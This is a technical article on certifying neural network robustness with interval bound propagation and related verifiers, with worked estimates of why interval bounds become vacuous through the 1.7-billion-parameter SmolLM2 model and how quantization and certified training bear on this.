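# Verifying the robustness of billion-parameter neural networks with interval bounds, and what quantization changes

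## Robustness certificates, interval bounds and quantization

Neural network verification proves statements about what a trained network will do, much as program verification does for ordinary code. The usual alternative is testing, which means running the network on many inputs and counting the failures. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried, and small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can flip a network's answer even when the network does well on ordinary data. A verifier, the software that attempts the proof, reasons about all the changed inputs at once, even though there are usually infinitely many.

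Even a small network can withstand a strong attack without being robust. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which an image classifier is tested on a handwritten eight. The test used projected gradient descent, a standard attack that moves step by step towards the most damaging change, for 200 steps with 10 random restarts. The network still classified the worst image this attack found as an eight. Exhaustive search over the same range of changes found an image that the network classified as a two.

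Most verifiers that go beyond very small networks use abstract interpretation, which Cousot and Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing ordinary programs. This method runs a program on a description of a set of values, such as "anything between 2 and 3", so that the result covers every run on values in that set. Researchers developed the neural network version mostly on image classifiers. Language models are far larger, and many people run them compressed, with numbers stored in eight or four bits. Size and compression both affect whether anyone can prove anything about such a model and which program the proof describes.

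### Local robustness

A classifier scores every possible answer and outputs the one with the highest score. A language model does the same when it picks its next token (a word or a piece of a word). The margin is the chosen answer's score minus the highest score among the other answers, so the answer stays the same as long as the margin stays above zero.

To ask about robustness, one first has to say which changes count. The perturbation region is the set of changed inputs that the question covers. The usual choice is a box: every number in the input may move up or down by at most ε, independently of the others. For an image with 256 grey levels, ε = 2/255 lets each pixel become two levels brighter or darker. Write f_i(x′) for the score of answer i on the changed input x′, and y for the original answer. The network is locally robust at x if

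min over all x′ in the region of [ f_y(x′) − max over i ≠ y of f_i(x′) ] > 0.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) use this form in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. A certificate of robustness is a proof that the inequality holds.

A local robustness certificate covers only a region around one sample input, so a certificate for one prompt does not establish robustness around another. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts local properties with global ones, which do not depend on any sample. For instance, a collision-avoidance network should direct an aircraft to turn right whenever an intruder approaches from the left. Such rules are hard to write for images and text because a single pixel, or a single coordinate of a word's numerical representation, has no meaning that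 a rule could refer to. Most work therefore stays local, and papers report the share of test inputs for which the proof succeeded.

Robustness also does not guarantee correctness. As Singh and colleagues point out, a useless network that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier takes a network, a region and a property. It returns "proved", "unknown", or "refuted" with an input that breaks the property. It is sound if it never returns "proved" for a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or refutes every property. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions with proofs, summarizes soundness as no false positives and completeness as no false negatives.

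Complete verifiers exist, but they can be slow because they may have to check many cases separately. Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If only one of these cases is possible at each ReLU, the whole network is linear over the region and easy to verify. A ReLU is unstable if both cases are possible within the region. A method called branch and bound first computes a rough bound on the margin. If that bound is inconclusive, the method splits the problem into the two cases of an unstable ReLU and tries again on each. In the worst case, every unstable ReLU doubles the work. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so nobody expects a method that is fast on all of them.

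Incomplete verifiers compute an outer bound instead of an exact answer. This bound is a range that contains every output the network can produce over the region. If the margin is positive throughout the range, the property is proved. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the part of the range that breaks the property may consist of outputs the network never produces. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a small example. Score ranges of [0.1, 0.2] for the first answer and [0.3, 0.4] for the second prove that the second always wins. Ranges of [0.1, 0.2] and [0.15, 0.4] overlap, so the network may or may not be robust. Showing that a network is fragile requires an actual input from the region that changes the answer, which a failed proof does not supply. A bound that is true but too wide to prove anything is called vacuous.

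A verifier's soundness is hard to check from outside because nobody knows the true answers to difficult problems. For this reason, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes SoundnessBench, a benchmark with counterexamples planted where standard attacks have trouble finding them. A verifier that reports a proof on one of those problems is wrong. Even a sound verifier proves properties of the network only as a mathematical object, a limit that no benchmark of this kind removes. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes networks whose deployed versions, running in different arithmetic, mislead every sound verifier known to its authors.

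### The interval rule

Interval bound propagation is the simplest incomplete method. It keeps one lower and one upper bound for each number in the network and pushes the bounds forward layer by layer. For a linear layer it is convenient to store each range as a centre μ and a radius r, so that the number lies between μ − r and μ + r. If the layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b, the new range is

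- new centre = Wμ + b
- new radius = |W| r

where |W| is the matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The absolute value is there because a weight of −3 on an input that can move by 0.1 moves the output by up to 0.3, whatever the sign, and in the worst case all the inputs move in the harmful direction together. Take a neuron with weights 2 and −3 and bias 1, whose two inputs both have centre 1 and radius 0.1. Its new centre is 2 − 3 + 1 = 0 and its new radius is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so its value lies in [−0.5, 0.5].

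For an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU or the sigmoid, one applies the function to both endpoints. ReLU turns [−0.5, 0.5] into [0, 0.5]. SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU used in language models, dips below zero before it rises, so the lower bound has to account for the bottom of the dip. When a network multiplies two of its own values, one computes all four products of their endpoints and keeps the smallest and the largest, so [−1, 1] times [−3, −2] gives [−3, 3].

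Each rule is sound, so chaining them gives a sound result. The verifier then takes the lower bound of the chosen answer's score and subtracts the highest upper bound among the other answers' scores. A positive difference certifies that the chosen answer is robust. Gowal and colleagues note that the whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. This efficiency is the main reason to consider intervals for a large model.

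They also describe an improvement that adds almost no computation. Suppose the last layer computes two scores from one number h in [0, 1], 2h + 1 for the chosen answer and 2h for its rival. Bounding the scores separately gives [1, 3] and [0, 2], so the computed worst-case margin is 1 − 2 = −1. Subtracting the two formulas first gives a margin of exactly 1. A careful implementation therefore folds the subtraction into the last linear layer.

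### A two-neuron example

The −1 in that calculation comes from a general weakness of intervals, which give the range of each number but not how the numbers vary together. In the simplest case, which Albarghouthi uses, x lies in [0, 1] and a network adds x and −x. The output is always 0, but intervals give [−1, 1].

Folding in the subtraction repairs the last layer only. Once there are activation functions in between, the loss can sink a proof. Take one input x in [−1, 1] and two neurons,

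a = ReLU(x + 1.5) and b = ReLU(x),

and let the margin be a − b. At x = −1 the neurons give 0.5 and 0, so the margin is 0.5. It climbs to 1.5 as x rises to 0 and stays there. The margin is never below 0.5 and the network is robust over the whole region.

The interval bounds are [0.5, 2.5] for a and [0, 1] for b. The lower bound on the margin is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is negative, so the proof fails. This bound combines the value of a at x = −1 with the value of b at x = 1, and no single input produces both.

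Linear relaxation bounds each neuron by linear functions of earlier ones, so the dependence on x survives. The input to a is never negative, which means that a equals x + 1.5 exactly. Neuron b is unstable. Between −1 and 1 the bent ReLU curve never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends, so b ≤ (x + 1)/2. Subtracting gives

a − b ≥ (x + 1.5) − (x + 1)/2 = x/2 + 1,

and the right-hand side is smallest at x = −1, where it equals 0.5. The proof succeeds, and here the bound happens to be exact.

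| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True minimum | 0.5 | robust |
| Intervals | −0.5 | unknown |
| Linear relaxation | 0.5 | proved |

Keeping linear relations does not always give exact bounds. Suppose both neurons compute ReLU(x), with x in [−1, 1], so their difference is always 0. The zonotope, one way of keeping linear relations, writes each neuron as 0.25 + 0.5x + 0.25e, where e is a new error term that accounts for the bend in ReLU and can take any value in [−1, 1]. The two neurons get separate error terms, which do not cancel, so the difference comes out as [−0.5, 0.5]. Intervals give [−1, 1]. The zonotope's range is half as wide, but its extra terms have to be carried through the rest of the network, which takes memory.

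How much precision intervals lose on a real network depends heavily on how the network was trained. Gowal and colleagues included the interval bounds in the training objective of their image classifiers, so the networks adapted to the method. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with ε = 2/255, intervals guaranteed an error rate of at most 55.88%. A much slower solver, exact when it finished in time, lowered that guarantee to 49.98% on the same network. The network was therefore robust on about 590 of the 10,000 test images for which intervals could not prove it. At ε = 8/255 the difference was only about half a percentage point. Networks trained in the ordinary way lack this advantage, and their bounds are often very loose. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, put the limit at around ten layers, beyond which intervals typically certify nothing of interest.

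### Perturbation regions for text

A small change is harder to define for a sentence than for an image, where a pixel can become slightly brighter. The two common definitions for sentences lead to certificates with quite different meanings.

One type of region is defined by lists of acceptable replacements for each word, and it contains every sentence the lists generate. It is finite and easy to explain but grows quickly: 20 words with five options each give about 95 trillion sentences. If only one or two words can change, running the model on every version proves robustness without bounds. For longer lists, Albarghouthi describes how a verifier can take, for each position, the smallest box that contains the numerical representations of all the permitted words. Together, the boxes contain every permitted sentence and much else. People also have to judge which replacements are acceptable,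 and they can get this wrong. Casadio and colleagues mention earlier work in which changing "good" to "best" altered whether one sentence followed from another. The correct answer had changed, so a robust network would have been wrong to keep its original answer.

The other answer is to perturb the embeddings, the vectors that a language model looks up in a table, one for each token. We can draw a box of half-width ε around the embeddings of a given prompt and seek a certificate over the box, as for an image. But the box contains a continuum of points, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens supplies only 50,000 vectors for each position, scattered through a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Nearly all the points in the box therefore correspond to no token, so no user can type them.

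A failure at some point in the box is not necessarily an attack that someone could carry out by typing, and a certificate over a small box may cover no text except the original prompt. Casadio and colleagues, who work with embeddings of whole sentences, call this mismatch between boxes and real text the embedding gap. In their experiments, shrinking the region made more of the proofs succeed, but the proven regions then contained fewer of the reworded sentences they were meant to cover. They got better results with boxes built around a sentence and its actual rewordings, rotated to fit the points more closely.

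Even a region that contains real sentences may include some that should be classified differently. Casadio and colleagues study a classifier that should recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model rephrased one such question as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. If the embedding of that sentence falls inside the box, the certificate guarantees that the classifier will mislabel it as a question about whether the user is talking to a machine.

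### Deterministic and statistical guarantees

The methods described so far give deterministic guarantees. If the bounds are sound, the property holds for every point in the region. A second family of methods gives guarantees that hold with a stated confidence.

The best known is randomised smoothing, which builds a new classifier from the old one. The new classifier changes the input at random, by adding noise or swapping words, runs the network, repeats this many times, and returns the most frequent answer. If one answer is more probable than the others by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that it remains the most probable for every input within a certain distance. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a large network, so the method estimates them from samples, and an unlucky sample can produce a false certificate. Casadio and colleagues put the typical chance of this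 at 0.01%. The settings they list for text classifiers allow a much higher chance, from 0.1% with 9,000 to about 30,000 samples up to 5% with 5,000 samples. At 5%, certifying 1,000 inputs could produce as many as 50 false certificates on average.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. A deployer who certifies that classifier but ships the original network, which answers after a single run, has no guarantee for the shipped network.

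Black-box methods draw inputs at random from the region and count failures, which gives only a statistical guarantee. If 5,000 random inputs produce no failure, then with 95% confidence less than about 0.06% of the region fails, measured by the sampling distribution. An attacker may still find any remaining failures by searching for them rather than sampling at random.

In return, statistical methods scale to larger networks, because they only need to run the model. In the tables that Casadio and colleagues compiled, the deterministic work on text covers networks of up to about a million parameters, and the smoothing work covers networks of up to about a billion.

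### Quantization

Language models usually keep their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers. Quantization replaces them with numbers from a much shorter list, with 256 values for eight bits or 16 for four. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, going from 16 bits to four shrinks the weights from 3.4 gigabytes to about 0.85, plus a small overhead.

The usual recipe has a scale s and a range of allowed integers. To store a number x, the software computes

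q = clip(round(x / s)),

keeps the integer q, and later reads the stored value back as s × q. Rounding picks the nearest integer. Clipping moves anything outside the allowed range to the nearest end of it. With four bits the integers commonly run from −8 to 7. Let s be 0.1. The number 0.234 becomes 2.34, rounds to 2 and comes back as 0.2, an error of 0.034. The number 1.13 becomes 11.3, rounds to 11, gets clipped to 7 and comes back as 0.7, an error of 0.43.

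The quantization step is the distance between neighbouring values that the format can represent. In an integer format it equals the scale. In low-bit floating-point formats the values are closer together near zero, so the step is smaller there. When nothing is clipped, rounding to the nearest value changes a number by at most half a step. A larger scale avoids clipping but makes the step larger. To fit 1.13 into the four-bit range above, s has to rise to about 0.16, which raises the worst rounding error for all the other numbers from 0.05 to 0.08. Because one large weight can reduce the precision of every weight that shares its scale, most software uses a separate scale for each row of a matrix or for each small group of weights.

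Verification depends heavily on which numbers are quantized. Weight-only quantization stores the weights in few bits and leaves the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes, in 16-bit floating point. The software converts the weights back to floating point before it multiplies. The result is an ordinary network with slightly different weights, so the interval rule applies with the new matrix in place of W, but its margins can differ from the original network's.

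Activation quantization rounds the intermediate values too, which adds an operation between the layers. An activation that used to vary smoothly now stays constant and then jumps by a whole step. With a fixed scale, the rounded value never decreases as the original value increases, so the endpoint rule for activation functions still applies. Some systems instead compute the scale for each input from the largest activation. Each rounded value then depends on other activations as well, so a verifier has to bound the scale before it can bound the rounded values.

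## Interval bounds computed through a 1.7-billion-parameter transformer

The effect of rounding on interval bounds depends on how the bounds behave before rounding. SmolLM2-1.7B, an openly available language model from Hugging Face, is small enough to work through by hand. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) provides a different and partly statistical kind of certificate for this model. This section considers what plain intervals would give. Every figure below without a named source is original arithmetic on the model's published dimensions, not the output of a verifier.

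### The model and its parameter count

SmolLM2-1.7B represents each token by a vector of 2,048 numbers, known as the residual stream. The model has 24 layers, and each layer adds to this vector twice. Attention adds information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network adds the result of a calculation on that token alone. Before each step, the model normalizes a copy of the vector, rescaling it to a standard size. After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector once more and multiplies it by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.

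*SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov et al., 2025) lists the model's 24 layers, width of 2,048, feed-forward width of 8,192 and 32 attention heads. It also states that the embeddings are tied, so one matrix serves as both the table of token vectors and the output matrix. A Hugging Face configuration file for a model derived from the instruction-tuned version gives a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and confirms that the linear layers have no biases. The parameter count follows from these numbers.

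| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings, shared with the output | 49,152 × 2,048 | 100,663,296 |
| Attention, four square matrices per layer | 24 × 4 × 2,048² | 402,653,184 |
| Feed-forward, three matrices per layer | 24 × 3 × 2,048 × 8,192 | 1,207,959,552 |
| Normalization gains | 49 × 2,048 | 100,352 |
| Total | | 1,711,376,384 |

At two bytes per parameter, the total is 3,422.75 megabytes. The model's own page, Hugging Face's *SmolLM2 1.7B*, reports a memory footprint of 3,422.76 megabytes in bfloat16, a 16-bit floating-point format. The two figures agree to within about 12 kilobytes, so the reconstruction has not missed a matrix. The rest of the calculation concentrates on the feed-forward layers because they contain about 70% of the parameters.

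### The cost of one interval pass

Running the model on a 128-token prompt takes one multiplication and one addition per weight per token, or about 440 billion operations. Interval propagation needs a pass for the centres and another for the radii, which doubles the total to about 880 billion. A graphics card that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would finish both passes in about a hundredth of a second. The radius pass uses the absolute values of the weights, which the verifier can compute as it reads them, so it needs no second copy of the model. It does store two numbers for each activation instead of one. Attention adds some work because it multiplies ranges by other ranges, but at this prompt length the linear layers still account for most of the work.

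Interval propagation is therefore affordable on this model, and would be on models many times larger. The trouble lies in the bounds it produces.

### Why two linear layers are worse than one

Suppose every input to a linear layer with 2,048 inputs can move by r. An output can then move by r times the sum of the absolute values in its row of the weight matrix. To estimate that sum, take the weights to be independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/2048, a scale at which the layer keeps its outputs about as large as its inputs. The average absolute value of such a weight is √(2/(π × 2048)), or about 0.0176, so the row sums to about

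2048 × 0.0176 ≈ 36.

The output's radius is 36r. This bound is exact for a single layer, but if every input moves by a random amount within its range, the output typically moves by only about 0.6r.

The interval bound becomes too wide at the second layer. Interval propagation multiplies the radius by 36 again, giving 36 × 36 ≈ 1,300 times r. But two linear layers with nothing between them are equivalent to a single linear layer with matrix W₂W₁. Each entry of that matrix is a sum of 2,048 terms with variance 1/2048² each, so the entries again have variance 1/2048 and the absolute values in each row again sum to about 36. The true radius is therefore about 36r, and the interval bound is about 36 times too wide.

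As in the two-neuron example, the excess comes from a combination of extremes that no single input produces. Here that combination is a corner of the box around the 2,048 intermediate values. A corner of the input box lies √2048 × r ≈ 45r from the centre, and a large random square matrix of this kind stretches a vector at most about twofold, so no input in the box moves the intermediate vector more than about 90r from its centre. A corner of the intermediate box is about 1,630r from that centre, 18 times as far.

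*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes how excess width in one layer's bounds compounds in the next. With random weights, each further linear layer multiplies the excess by 36. Ten consecutive linear layers give bounds about 10¹⁴ times too wide, which is consistent with the limit of around ten layers that Casadio and colleagues give for intervals on ordinarily trained networks.

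Real weights may start out close to independent Gaussian numbers, but training changes them. The configuration file on Hugging Face gives 0.02 as the standard deviation for initial weights, so the absolute values in a row initially sum to about 33. For a row of length 1 (the square root of the sum of its squared weights), this sum can range from 1, when only one weight is nonzero, to 45, when all the weights have the same magnitude. Gaussian weights give 36, which is near the top of this range, so a trained row of the same length that relies on a few large weights would widen a box less. Training can also make rows longer, which would widen the box more.

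The overestimate also depends on the signs of the weights. Intervals overestimate the output range of two layers because positive and negative contributions cancel in W₂W₁ but not in |W₂||W₁|. If all the weights were positive, the two-layer interval bound would be exact. Trained matrices lie somewhere between that case and the random one. The 36 is therefore an estimate of scale, and anyone with the weights can compute the actual row sums in seconds.

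### One box through the feed-forward layers

Between its linear layers the model also normalizes, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies values together and adds the result to the residual stream.

Normalization is the only one of these steps that limits the width. SmolLM2 uses RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain γ:

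y_k = γ_k x_k / √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d).

Since x_k² is one of the terms under the root, |y_k| cannot exceed |γ_k|√d, or about 45 times the gain when d = 2,048. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding limit of |γ_k|√(d − 1) for LayerNorm, a variant that first subtracts the mean, and note that it holds for any perturbation size and any number of preceding layers.

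An interval verifier can use this cap to keep its bounds finite, but the cap holds for every possible prompt. If the box after the final normalization has reached the cap in every coordinate, it contains the final vectors of all prompts. Since the model doesn't output the same token for every prompt, no token scores highest throughout that box, and the bound is vacuous.

We can estimate how soon a box reaches the cap by starting just before a feed-forward layer, with residual values of typical size 1, gains of 1, and a box of radius 0.001 in every coordinate. The weights are still Gaussian, with variance one over the number of inputs. We also assume the first normalization leaves the radius unchanged, which slightly understates the width of the intervals.

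The feed-forward layer first computes two vectors of 8,192 numbers each, called the gate and the up projection. Both have radius 36 × 0.001 = 0.036. It then applies SiLU to the gate and multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The radius of a product is roughly the sum of each factor's size times the other's radius, which averages about 0.81 × 0.036 ≈ 0.029 over Gaussian values. The third matrix brings the 8,192 numbers back to 2,048. The absolute values in each of its longer rows sum to about 72, so the radius becomes 72 × 0.029 ≈ 2.1, more than three times the values' typical size of 0.6.

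After one feed-forward layer, a perturbation of one part in a thousand grows into an interval several times wider than the size of the values it bounds. The true radius, estimated from the layer's slope, is about 0.03, so interval bounds overstate it by a factor of nearly 70.

The model then adds this output to the residual stream. The two terms depend on the same input and could partly cancel, but interval arithmetic adds their radii. At the next normalization, the verifier has to find the smallest root mean square that the box allows. With a radius of 2.1, most coordinates could be zero, so the minimum is about 0.17, while the actual value is about 1.2. Dividing by this minimum gives bounds of about ±13 for normalized values whose typical size is 1. The gate and up projections that follow have bounds of about ±460, and their product has bounds of about ±210,000. After the third matrix,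 the radius is about 15 million.

| Stage | Typical size of the values | True radius, estimated | Interval radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at the start | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| First gate and up projections | 1 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Residual stream after one feed-forward layer | 1.2 | 0.03 | 2.1 |
| Residual stream after two | 1.3 | 0.05 | 15 million |

The third normalization brings the bounds back to the cap of 45, and they no longer carry any information about the prompt. 22 of SmolLM2's feed-forward layers remain at this point. The calculation also leaves out attention, whose output would further widen the bounds on the same residual stream.

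Starting with a smaller box does not make the method work. While the box stays small, each feed-forward layer multiplies its radius by roughly 2,100, less a correction because the residual values also grow. Over 24 layers, the radius grows by a factor of about 10⁷², so the starting radius would need to be smaller than 10⁻⁷². Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers near 1 are almost 0.01 apart, so a box that small contains no representable input except the original one, which the verifier could check by running the model once.

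This conclusion does not depend on the exact row sums. If they were 10 throughout, instead of 36 and 72, the growth over 24 layers would still be about 10³⁸. If the residual values were ten times larger relative to what each layer adds, the growth per layer would fall tenfold, to about 200, which still compounds far past any usable limit. The conclusion would change only if the row sums were close to 1 or the weights had very little cancellation, and nothing in ordinary training favors either.

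### The price of keeping the dependencies

Linear relaxation addresses this fault by computing the product of two linear layers as it passes backwards through them, which preserves the cancellation. In the purely linear example above, it would remove the excess factor of 36. However, it requires one coefficient for every pair of a neuron and an input number.

Take a prompt of 128 tokens with a box around every embedding. The input then has 128 × 2,048 = 262,144 numbers that can vary. One feed-forward layer has 8,192 neurons per token, which makes 1,048,576 in all. The coefficients for the lower bounds alone number

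1,048,576 × 262,144 ≈ 275 billion,

and take up about 1.1 terabytes at 32 bits each. The upper bounds need as much again. This is one layer of 24, and its lower bounds alone would fill fourteen 80-gigabyte graphics cards. If the box covers only one token's embedding, the input has 2,048 varying numbers and the same coefficients take about 8.6 gigabytes, which fits on one card. Both counts let every position depend on every other. In a language model each token depends only on itself and the tokens before it, which roughly halves the first figure and reduces the second unless the perturbed token comes first.

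A verifier can avoid holding all these coefficients at once by working through the neurons in batches or splitting the table across several cards, but it still has to do the multiplications. Each bound on a neuron requires a pass back through all the earlier layers, which takes about as much computation as running the model forwards through them. Bounding only the gate and up projections, from above and below, takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations for one 128-token prompt. The card that finished the interval pass in a hundredth of a second would need more than two days for this, or around half that if the verifier exploited the order of the tokens.

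One could also tighten the bounds neuron by neuron. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* describes how to do this by solving one optimization problem for each neuron's minimum value and another for its maximum. For the gate and up projections of SmolLM2 on 128 tokens, this would require solving about 100 million problems.

A compromise that takes less computation uses intervals for the middle layers and linear relaxation only for the final margin. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes this combination, called CROWN-IBP, as a training method. On an ordinarily trained SmolLM2, it would fail as intervals do, because the linear bounds on an activation function depend on the range of its input. For an exact range of a few hundredths, a straight line follows SiLU closely. Over ±460, a line that bounds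 SiLU from above must be about 230 above the curve at the midpoint, and that error then passes through every later layer.

Zhang and colleagues keep only the most important dependencies and study a narrower property, whether an attention head keeps giving most weight to the same token. They report that methods that carry a set forward one layer at a time become impractical on pretrained transformers, because every layer adds new terms to the set's description. They instead approximate a whole stack of layers by its slope at the original input and discard all but 128 directions. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, about a fifth as many as SmolLM2, this certified 41.1% of the cases, whereas random sampling and attacks found no failure in 90.9%. Each sample took about 2,700 seconds. For several layers at once, their working version estimates the approximation error from samples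 and enlarges it by a safety factor, so the 41.1% depends partly on sampling. They also have a proved bound on that error, but it is much looser.

### Training a network for tight intervals

This assumes a network that was not trained for verification. Gowal and colleagues' image classifiers had useful interval bounds because they were trained to have them, and a language model trained the same way might have them too.

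Certified training works as follows. For each training example, the software draws the box, propagates intervals through the network, and collects the worst scores that the bounds allow: the lowest for the correct answer and the highest for every other. It then computes the ordinary training loss on these worst-case scores and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Starting with the full box would swamp the training, so the method increases ε from zero over many passes through the data. Gowal and colleagues also shift the emphasis gradually, with the loss

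κ × (loss on the clean input) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the worst-case scores),

in which κ falls from 1 to 0.

Interval training produces a network whose layers cancel less. Melis and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Mao and colleagues that it improves propagation tightness, which is roughly how close the layer-by-layer bounds come to the best box for the whole network. In the two-layer example, training would reduce the factor of 36 towards 1. Surprisingly, training with tighter relaxations gives worse results than training with intervals. Melis and colleagues pass on one possible explanation, that the tighter bounds are harder to optimize because they change abruptly as the weights change.

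Low cancellation restricts what a network can compute, because subtracting one feature from another is a form of cancellation. This probably accounts for part of the loss in accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues state that certified networks generally do far worse on clean data than conventionally trained ones. Melis and colleagues report results for their method, AD-CERT, which trains a network to imitate a "teacher" of the same design while keeping the interval bounds small. The teacher is first trained on attacked images. In the table, certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust. The results for training with intervals alone come from an earlier benchmark that Melis and colleagues cite.

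| Images and ε | Teacher, accuracy | AD-CERT, accuracy | AD-CERT, certified | Intervals alone, accuracy | Intervals alone, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 93.98% | 98.54% | 93.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 65.08% | 67.49% | 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 35.84% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 28.19% | 26.77% | 19.82% |

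The guarantee barely reduces accuracy on handwritten digits. On small colour photographs, it lowers accuracy relative to the teachers by 7 to 20 percentage points with AD-CERT, and by 20 to 25 with intervals alone. The gap to a conventional classifier is larger, because training the teachers to resist attack had already reduced their accuracy. The verifier could prove some robustness for the students, whereas it certified none of the first ten images it tried on any of the teachers, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each.

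AD-CERT's better figures depend on more than intervals. Recent methods weaken the interval term in training, which restores accuracy, but intervals alone often cannot certify the resulting networks. Melis and colleagues therefore try intervals first, then linear relaxations, and finally branch and bound. Certifying the CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255 took about three days. Linear relaxations and branch and bound become very computationally demanding at 1.7 billion parameters. A language model certified by intervals alone would need training that puts more weight on the interval term, and the last two columns are probably a better guide to how much accuracy it would lose, if they apply to text at all.

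Any single pair of accuracies also depends on how the training method was tuned. Kaulen and colleagues tuned several certified training methods automatically and looked for every setting at which one kind of accuracy could not be raised without lowering the other. They often found settings that beat the published ones on both, so earlier papers had tuned their methods poorly. With all methods tuned equally well, the progress of recent years looked smaller than claimed, especially for larger ε. The amount of accuracy lost to certification is therefore somewhat uncertain even on these benchmarks, though the trade-off remained after tuning.

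Melis and colleagues use a seven-layer network, which they describe as the standard design in this field. SmolLM2 has 24 layers, each with several matrices in succession, plus attention. Hugging Face trained SmolLM2-1.7B on 11 trillion tokens with 256 H100 graphics processors, and certified training would multiply that computation. According to Melis and colleagues, the interval objective doubles the computation in each training step, and AD-CERT with the eight attack steps it uses for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 raises it about tenfold. Finding good settings would take still more computation. One benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues discuss needed up to 250 evaluations for this, which is feasible for a seven-layer image classifier but hardly for a language model.

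Deterministic certified training has reached the billion-parameter range by another method. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trains image classifiers with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Most earlier systems of this type had at most 32 million parameters. The certificates rest on a Lipschitz constant K, a number such that moving the input by a distance δ moves the output by at most Kδ. If a classifier chooses between two answers by the sign of a single score s, no input change smaller than |s|/K can alter its answer. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid K for the network, but usually one much larger than necessary. LipNeXt keeps the bound tight by using orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, so the product stays at 1 however many layers there are.

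So size alone does not rule out deterministic certificates. But LipNeXt is a design for new networks and does not work on SmolLM2's existing weights. Hu and colleagues also replace attention, which offers no simple way to control the Lipschitz constant, with an operation that shifts some of the features to neighbouring positions in the image. Their guarantee covers a ball, in which the total length of the change is limited, whereas intervals cover a box. Interval bounds would still grow about 36-fold at every layer with orthogonal matrices, because the absolute values in each row of a random orthogonal matrix of width 2,048 also sum to about 36, even though a stack of such matrices never lengthens a perturbation.

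## Fitting a verifier into GPU memory

Linear relaxation could need more than a terabyte of memory to store the coefficients for a single layer of SmolLM2-1.7B. Verifiers also run out of memory on much smaller networks, and some developers have found ways to fit more of the calculation onto their hardware.

### The verification competition

Since 2020, developers have compared their tools at a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. Researchers propose benchmarks, which are sets of related instances, each consisting of a network, a property to check and a time limit. The organizers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, and the largest graphics card available has 24 gigabytes of memory. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

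The largest network with a stated size in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. SmolLM2 has twelve times as many. The VGG-16 benchmark has only 18 instances, which allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528 input numbers.

SmolLM2 is a transformer, and the networks in the benchmark devoted to transformers are far smaller still. They are two image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, less than a twenty-thousandth of SmolLM2's. They have two and three layers, and their designers replaced the usual normalization with batch normalization, a fixed linear function once training ends. Another benchmark includes transformers among its image generators, which have up to 68 million parameters, but only five input numbers vary.

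The only quantized networks on the list are traffic-sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, and nearly all of those parameters are restricted to +1 or −1. No benchmark is described as using a four-bit or eight-bit format. Casadio and colleagues proposed a text benchmark that supplies 1,080 instances, almost a third of the main track. Its verified network has about 4,000 parameters and takes 30 numbers as input. A language model converts each sentence into those numbers, and the proof does not cover the language model.

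The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, leaving about 6% unsolved, compared with about 21% for PyRAT in third place. These shares are approximate because the organizers' tallies are slightly inconsistent, listing 25 benchmarks for one tool in a track of 24. Of the instances it solved, α,β-CROWN proved the property in 1,982 (59% of all instances) and found a counterexample in the other 1,182.

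The 6% depends on which instances the proposers select and what time limits they set, so it does not estimate how often verification fails in general. For the transformers, they removed every image that a strong attack could flip or that a simple linear relaxation could certify, and they allowed 100 seconds per remaining image. Time limits elsewhere in the main track range from 20 seconds for the text classifiers to an average of 20 minutes for VGG-16.

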